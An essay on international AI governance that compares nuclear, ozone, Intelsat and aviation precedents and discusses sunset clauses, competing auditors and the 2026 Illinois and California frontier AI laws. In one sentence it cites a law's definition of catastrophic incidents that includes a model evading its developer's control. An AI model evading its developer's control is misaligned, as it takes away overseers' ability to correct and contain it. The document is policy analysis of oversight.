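The amount of uranium a bomb needs has changed little in decades. If AI training keeps getting three times as efficient each year, the computation needed for a given capability would fall about 700-fold in six years, the time governments took to respond to Iraq's secret programme. It would fall about 14-fold in the time between the Montreal decisions of June 1990 and November 1992. The protocol's six-month wait before a new limit takes effect would matter much less, because the computation needed would fall only 1.7-fold in that time. An AI authority could therefore use Montreal's procedure if its members could agree on new limits every few months, which is faster than anyone in the four cases had to work.

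The companies that made CFCs also had less to lose than AI companies do. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of revenue at DuPont, the largest producer, which could hope to sell the substitutes. The historian Ferguson (2026) assumes in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle will invest between $4 trillion and $9 trillion over the next five years. A limit on the most capable models would threaten much of what that money is meant to buy. Aviation is a more hopeful comparison for ordinary safety standards. Airlines gain when passengers stop worrying about crashes, and AI companies might gain similarly from rules that made their products more trustworthy.

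Ferguson wants the United States and China to use their joint lead to keep the most dangerous models from spreading, as the nuclear powers did with the bomb in the late 1960s. His example of such a model is Anthropic's Mythos, which found serious flaws in widely used software that people had missed for decades. But he cites Anthropic's estimate that others, including open-source developers, would match Mythos within 6 to 18 months. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took longer than that just to come into force after countries began signing it.

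Ferguson argues that China should want an agreement now because it is behind and has reason to fear an American attack. The Soviet Union was in much the same position in 1946 but preferred to build its own bomb. He himself notes that the Soviets weren't ready to discuss limits until they had caught up. China may judge its interests differently, but the precedent is discouraging. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that researchers generally draw cautionary lessons from the Baruch Plan, although some revived the idea of international control in 2024.

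A treaty like the one Ferguson proposes would also leave the two leaders free to race each other. The closer precedent for limiting the leaders themselves is the series of arms treaties between Washington and Moscow that began in 1972. The last of these, New START, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that nuclear limits were easier to accept because a country gains little from more weapons once it can be sure of striking back after an attack. They see no obvious point at which a country would stop gaining from better AI.

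## Ways to coordinate while keeping competition

The treaties on nuclear weapons, ozone, biological weapons and aviation let countries run their own industries. Several designs for governing AI would also set a common rule against the worst outcomes and otherwise let countries and companies try different approaches.

| Design | Decided in common | Left to others | How people notice a mistake | How they undo it |
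|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow mandate | A short list of catastrophes to prevent | Every other rule about AI | Accidents and near misses, though the cost of a ban is hard to see | Members amend the list |
| Temporary authority | The rules, for a fixed period | What comes afterwards | A review before the end date | Members let the powers lapse |
| Overlapping authorities | Little beyond sharing information | Most rules | Places with other rules get better results | Each authority changes its own rule |
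| Competing auditors | The result that every developer must reach | How to reach it and how to check it | An auditor's clients miss the target | The government withdraws the auditor's licence |
| Freedom to leave or experiment | Which rules may differ | The rules themselves, within that area | People compare results, or move away | A community ends its trial |

### A mandate limited to catastrophe

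Suppose ten countries have AI developers. In nine of them, the yearly chance of causing a worldwide disaster is 0.1 per cent, and in the tenth it is 5 per cent. The world's total risk is then about 5.9 per cent a year. If the nine careful countries cut their risk to zero, the total would still be 5 per cent, but if the tenth instead cut its risk to 0.1 per cent, the total would fall to about 1 per cent. The least careful country therefore accounts for most of the risk, which is a good reason to have a common minimum safety standard. This reasoning doesn't apply to a chatbot that gives bad tax advice, because the harm falls mainly on people in the country that allowed it.

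Countries may also lower their standards to attract business, as they have cut company taxes. The average corporate tax rate fell from about 40 per cent in 1980 to under 25 per cent today. In 2021 more than 130 governments agreed on a minimum of 15 per cent for large multinationals and left each country free to charge more. The United States threatened to retaliate, and in January 2026 the governments agreed to exempt American-owned groups from the main parts of the scheme. A common minimum can limit this kind of competition, but a strong enough country may get out of it. In *The world isn't governing AI fast enough* (2026), Bremmer writes that the two strongest countries seem to be heading for confrontation over AI.

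Hanson's concern about cultural drift is also a reason to prefer a narrow mandate to a broad one. In *Cultural Scope*, he suggests that drift is probably less severe when culture fixes fewer things at the largest scale, so one partial remedy is to let more of life vary locally. He is thinking more of norms than of regulations, and he admits that nobody understands very well what determines how much a culture fixes. But a body that could only forbid a few kinds of AI system would leave cultures free to vary in nearly everything he worries about.

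Keeping the mandate narrow is difficult. The frontier AI law that Illinois passed in 2026 counts an incident as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). A faulty hospital system could meet that threshold, so California's SB 53, which Illinois followed closely, also limits the definition to certain kinds of incident, such as help with weapons of mass destruction or a model evading its developer's control.

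Officials can widen a mandate without changing its wording. The UN Charter lets the Security Council act against threats to international peace, and in 2014 the council declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa such a threat. A 1962 American law lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security, and in 2025 President Trump used it to put tariffs on kitchen cabinets. The political scientists Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore argued in *Rules for the World* (2004) that international organisations tend to expand because of how their experts define problems. The International Monetary Fund, for example, began by helping countries through temporary payment difficulties, decided that bad economic policies were causing them, and came to advise on much of the economy.

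The Montreal Protocol's members widened its scope more openly, by amending it to cover hydrofluorocarbons. An AI authority could also require an amendment for each addition to its list and let an independent court strike down rules that fall outside it. This would delay the response to a new danger, since some countries take years to ratify an amendment.

### Intelsat's interim terms

A temporary authority can start work before its members agree on permanent terms. The main precedent is Intelsat, which the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries founded in 1964 to own and run a global system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States wanted a quick agreement on terms that favoured it, and promised in return to renegotiate them.

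Votes depended on how much each country used the system. The United States began with 60.1 per cent, and its share could not fall below 50.5 per cent. But 14 kinds of important decision needed 12.5 per cent on top of the American share. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 per cent between them, so some Europeans had to agree. If a budget, contract or launch was still not agreed after 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent. The Europeans could therefore delay these decisions but not block them. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

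The founders hoped to have permanent terms in force by 1970, but talks began in February 1969 and the new terms took effect in February 1973. They capped the American share at 40 per cent, however much the United States used the system. They also replaced COMSAT, an American company, as manager by 1979, and created a procedure for setting up separate regional systems, which the interim terms had not allowed.

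Intelsat shows that a powerful country can agree to give up much of its control and then do so. However, the interim terms had no end date and stayed in force until the members replaced them, so the three-year delay kept the United States in charge. The United States also needed other countries' cooperation to get ground stations built there. A project that had built superintelligence might not need anyone else, and nine years would probably be far too long for the other members to wait to renegotiate.

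Much of the later correction came from competition. Intelsat's members built their own domestic satellite systems in the 1970s and regional ones in the 1980s, and in the 1990s Intelsat lost much of its telephone business to fibre-optic cables. Its members privatised it in 2001. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* draws heavily on Intelsat and tries to avoid locking in major decisions, but it also proposes giving the project a monopoly on AGI, in law or in practice. That might prevent a race, but it would also remove the kind of pressure that changed Intelsat.

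### Whether temporary powers end

An expiry clause requires the supporters of a council's powers to win a vote to keep them, instead of requiring opponents to win one to end them. If a ten-member council needs seven votes to act, any four members can preserve permanent powers by blocking repeal. With an expiry clause, any four can end the powers by refusing to renew them.

Expiry clauses have a poor record with security powers. Britain's Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act within days of the Birmingham pub bombings of 1974, and kept renewing or replacing it until a permanent law replaced it in 2001. In the United States, 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act of 2001 were due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress made 14 of them permanent. Australia gave its intelligence agency new powers of questioning and detention for three years in 2003,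 then extended them for ten more. Nicola McGarrity, Rishi Gulati and George Williams reviewed the Australian clauses in 2012 and concluded that they had done little to make Parliament reconsider the powers.

Sunset clauses are especially weak when the person who holds a power can renew it alone. A national emergency in the United States lapses after a year unless the president continues it. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and it was still in force in 2026.

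Some temporary powers do end on schedule. Most of those in Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 lapsed within two years. But people could see that the pandemic was becoming less dangerous. A successful halt on superintelligence might look just as necessary every year, because nobody would have built what it forbade.

Between 1976 and 1981, thirty-six American states also put expiry dates on ordinary agencies. They passed general "sunset" laws, which closed agencies on a fixed date unless the legislature renewed them. In a survey published in 1990, Richard Kearney found that about a third of these states had repealed or suspended the laws. Reviews took a lot of legislators' time, and lobbyists defended the agencies they liked. Texas, which gives these reviews to a commission with its own staff, has abolished around 40 agencies outright since 1977 and merged around 50 others. An AI authority's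 members would probably need an independent reviewer like this, because the authority's own staff would have an interest in renewal.

Expiry can also remove good rules by accident. A rule with a 90 per cent chance of renewal each time has a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten renewals. The authority could reduce this danger by having a weaker rule take effect automatically when one lapses, such as licensing in place of a ban.

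The right interval between reviews depends on how quickly evidence arrives. Hanson (2026) argues in *Innovation Without Feedback Is Drift* that people should innovate only as fast as they get feedback on what they try. A compute threshold could need revision every year as algorithms improve. It might take five or ten years to judge the authority's overall mandate, but AI could change so much in that time that members would also want a way to call an early review.

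### Many authorities at once

The political economist Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career studying places where several independent bodies governed the same area, an arrangement researchers call polycentric. Around 1970 she compared policing in three small Indianapolis suburbs that had their own forces with policing in similar neighbourhoods patrolled by the large city force. Residents of the suburbs reported fewer crimes against them and faster help, and they rated their police more highly. Her later work found that larger organisations had advantages in tasks such as running crime laboratories, so a city might sensibly have many patrol forces but only one laboratory.

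AI governance could be divided similarly. An international body could track advanced chips, because a chip that disappears in one country can turn up in another, while each country's hospital regulators could decide how doctors use AI. More than one national institute could also test the same model, which would make it harder for a developer to hide a problem by winning over one regulator. Having separate regulators helped after the 737 MAX crashes, when other countries could ground the aircraft before the United States did.

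Ostrom thought the same approach could help with climate change while the world waited for a global agreement. But she warned in 2010 that activity can move to places with weaker rules, that some groups can benefit without contributing, and that inconsistent policies can undermine each other. All three problems would be more serious with AI if one careless developer could cause a worldwide disaster.

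Strict rules can spread, just as weak ones can. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect in *Trading Up* (1995), after the state's car emission standards. Carmakers met those standards so they could sell in California, which made stricter standards cheaper and more popular elsewhere. Illinois legislators hope for a similar effect with AI. California, New York and Illinois have about 20 per cent of the American population but, the legislators estimate, about 40 per cent of the country's AI market, so WTOP News describes their laws as in effect a national standard. The states can influence companies that want to sell there, but not a foreign laboratory that builds a model for its own government.

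Lawyers disagree about how much these state laws vary. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call them a patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common template with shared definitions and thresholds. If the laws are that uniform, companies will find it cheaper to comply, but the states will learn less from each other. The main comparison will be between Illinois, which requires annual audits, and the other two states. Illinois also bars its own cities and counties from regulating AI, so the rules will not vary within the state.

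### Auditors who compete for clients

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a way to put competition into regulation itself. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they argue that governments lack the expertise to write detailed rules for AI, and that companies shouldn't write their own. Their scheme has four steps:

1. A government decides what result it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents.
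2. It licenses private regulators that can show they have a way to achieve it.
3. Each AI company must hire one of them and follow its rules.
4. The government checks the results and withdraws the licence of any regulator whose clients miss the target.

The private regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways of reaching the target, and a company that disliked one regulator's methods could switch to another regulator. Officials would need to know what result they wanted, but much less about how to achieve it. This answers part of Hayek's objection.

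This works best when accidents happen often enough to measure their rate. Suppose the target for self-driving cars is one injury crash per million miles, and a regulator's clients drive 100 million miles. If they meet the target, they should have about 100 crashes, and chance would rarely move the number by more than about 20. If they have 150, they are almost certainly doing worse than the target.

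Catastrophes are too rare for a government to judge regulators by them. Suppose the target for AI laboratories is one disaster in every 1,000 years of a laboratory's work, and a regulator supervises five laboratories for ten years. If the regulator meets the target, it has a 95 per cent chance of seeing no disaster. If its laboratories are ten times as dangerous, it still has a 60 per cent chance, so ten years without a disaster are only weak evidence that a regulator is doing well. The government would have to judge regulators by something else, such as near misses or the results of surprise tests, and it would need to know which of these predict a disaster.

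Private regulators might also attract clients by being lenient. In a 2013 study of 28 million vehicle emissions tests in New York State, Victor Bennett and three colleagues found that garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars. Drivers whose cars failed were less likely to come back.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a remedy. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Esther Duflo and three colleagues changed the system for some of the 473 factories they studied. They assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had someone else repeat some of the auditors' measurements. The auditors became 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. But the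 experiment lasted only two years, and pollution readings are easier to check than an AI model's hidden dangers.

Random assignment also removes much of the competition that Hadfield and Clark want, since clients can't choose the better auditor either. A government could keep some of it by giving more clients to auditors whose findings stand up to later checks. *Both Eyes Open* (2023), a modelling study by Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han, finds that if the government pays private regulators only for catching unsafe companies, companies learn to behave only as well as the amount of checking requires, and regulators have little reason to improve. The study recommends paying regulators by default and withholding the money when they miss something they should have found.

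### The auditing laws of 2026

Illinois and California have each adopted part of the idea. Illinois requires the audits but does not license the auditors. California is setting up a system for approving auditors but does not require anyone to hire them.

The Illinois law applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. From January 2028, each must have an independent auditor check every year whether it follows its own safety framework (National Law Review, *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, 2026). The auditor's full report goes to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, and the public gets a redacted summary. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and the penalties are small for companies of this size, at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham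 & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

From 2029, anyone who carries out an AI audit required for compliance with California law must register with the state. Auditors can also apply for a higher status as "independent verification organisations". According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), auditors may not have a financial interest that would affect their judgement, review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who, within the past year, was responsible at the client for the subject of the audit. These rules prevent some conflicts of interest, but a developer that gets a harsh report may still hire a different auditor next time.

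Developers in California have one reason to volunteer for an audit. If a company is sued over harm from its model, a court may treat the audit as relevant, though not conclusive. An early version of the bill would have gone much further by giving certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. That would have increased demand for audits, but also made a lenient auditor far more valuable to a careless company.

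Neither state has set a public target like the one in Hadfield and Clark's scheme. Illinois has auditors check developers against frameworks that the developers write themselves, so a company could pass by promising little. TechNet, an industry group, complained that auditors would make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* (2026). The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, answered that specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work. There may well be enough auditors, but they would still need a standard for what counts as safe.

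Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, another industry group, opposed the California laws because they might add to a confusing mix of standards, while OpenAI supported them and asked Congress for mandatory national rules. Nine days after signing the laws, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered faster deadlines and asked for advice on placing auditors inside AI companies and on a "kill switch" for the most advanced models. California may therefore move closer to direct supervision before anyone knows how well ordinary audits work.

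### Leaving, and trying things locally

People and countries need different rules for leaving. A person who moves abroad because of a bad AI rule does no harm to those who stay, but a country that leaves a ban on dangerous systems can restart the race to build them for everybody. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires only three months' notice, and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. A sensible agreement would therefore make it hard for countries to leave the short list of bans and easy to leave everything else.

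Countries, states and cities can also learn from each other without anybody leaving. In a 2006 study of children's health insurance in the United States, Craig Volden found that states tended to copy the policies of other states that had succeeded in insuring more poor children. The results were available within a few years and were largely comparable across states, which made it easier to copy the successful ones.

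A central government can also run trials, but the results may be biased. Shaoda Wang and David Yang studied 633 policy experiments that China's government began between 1980 and 2020. More than 80 per cent took place in areas that were richer than average. Local politicians who hoped for promotion put extra money and effort into making the experiments succeed, which other places couldn't repeat when the policy became national. The government did not fully allow for these biases when it interpreted the results. A world government would face the same problem, and there would be no independent country whose experience could reveal its mistakes. It could choose test sites by lottery and let outsiders publish the results, but it would have to accept findings that embarrassed it.

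### Hanson's turn towards deliberate steering

Hanson now wants people to steer cultural change deliberately. In a post on how to fix cultural drift, Hanson rejects two ways of restarting the old kind of cultural evolution, a collapse into poverty and war or a split into many isolated societies. He calls these terrible or infeasible. His most promising remedies all replace accidental variation and selection with steering, and he says this requires three things:

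- **Knowledge:** people must learn how to track and manage a culture, perhaps by starting with companies.
- **Competence:** governments must become better at reaching the goals people give them, through futarchy or government for profit, for example.
- **Values:** people must care more about whether their way of life will last, or accept institutions that favour this indirectly.

He thinks the change in values is the hardest. The knowledge may also be hard to get. A reader with experience of several companies replied that starting a new company is almost always easier than repairing an old one's culture, which is an argument for selection.

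*Directed Culture Trials* (Hanson, 2026) offers three ways to keep cultures adaptive without mass death or fragmentation. First, businesses could run most areas of life. Second, small groups could choose their policies by market estimates of how well the group will survive and spread. Third, big groups could use market estimates to pursue a large goal that a collapsing civilisation couldn't reach. In *Capitalist ≠ Voluntary*, Hanson suggests that the first might include paying parents with a share of their children's future taxes, which they could sell to investors. He calls all three long shots.

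The method for small groups needs a measure of success. Hanson's *Toward Adaption Futures* suggests surveying people around the world on hundreds or thousands of habits and beliefs, then repeating the survey in a century or two to see how much of each group's culture later people had inherited. Traders would bet on the result, and a group could reward leaders who raised its price in this market and dismiss those who lowered it. As with futarchy, one weakness is the long wait before bets settle.

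Hanson expects people to need many experiments, whichever method they choose. He compares these to how companies test a product, first as a concept, then as a prototype, and later in field and market trials. Insular groups with unusual norms could try different ways of living, and society might sometimes excuse people who break a moral rule if others can learn from it.

Such trials would need many communities. Suppose a new norm raises the average number of children per woman by 0.1, and this average varies between communities with a standard deviation of 0.3. Researchers would need about 140 communities with the norm and 140 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect by the usual statistical standard. To detect an effect of 0.3, they would need only about 16 in each group. There aren't enough countries for the larger trial, but there are plenty of towns and religious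 communities. Researchers would still have to wait for the children to be born, and longer to learn how the children fared.

The norms that worry Hanson most may be the hardest to test through local experiments. Hanson (2026) says in *Five Slogans Re Cultural Drift* that basic values are difficult to vary locally because cultures punish people who depart from them. Someone with authority over all the communities would have to protect the dissenting ones and decide which experiments were too cruel to allow, especially for children who hadn't chosen to take part.

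So Hanson is closer to the supporters of collective control than his warnings about world government suggest. *Skinner, Stewart, Wilson on Deliberate Culture* (Hanson, 2026) discusses four earlier writers who also wanted to manage cultural evolution, partly through government. One, the biologist David Sloan Wilson, wants a world government designed to maximise the world's welfare. Hanson objects that none of the four explains how to make leaders manage a culture well instead of pretending to do so while serving themselves and their allies. He also doubts that maximising welfare is the same as keeping a culture adaptive.

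Despite these large disagreements about the goal and how to control the people in charge, Wilson and Hanson both accept that somebody should steer. They have moved much less toward agreement on AI. In his post on fixing drift, Hanson still calls it lucky that businesses run most of the AI world, and fears that people will restrict them. This is in some tension with his own rule about feedback, because a developer that releases a system with irreversible effects may get feedback too late to use it.
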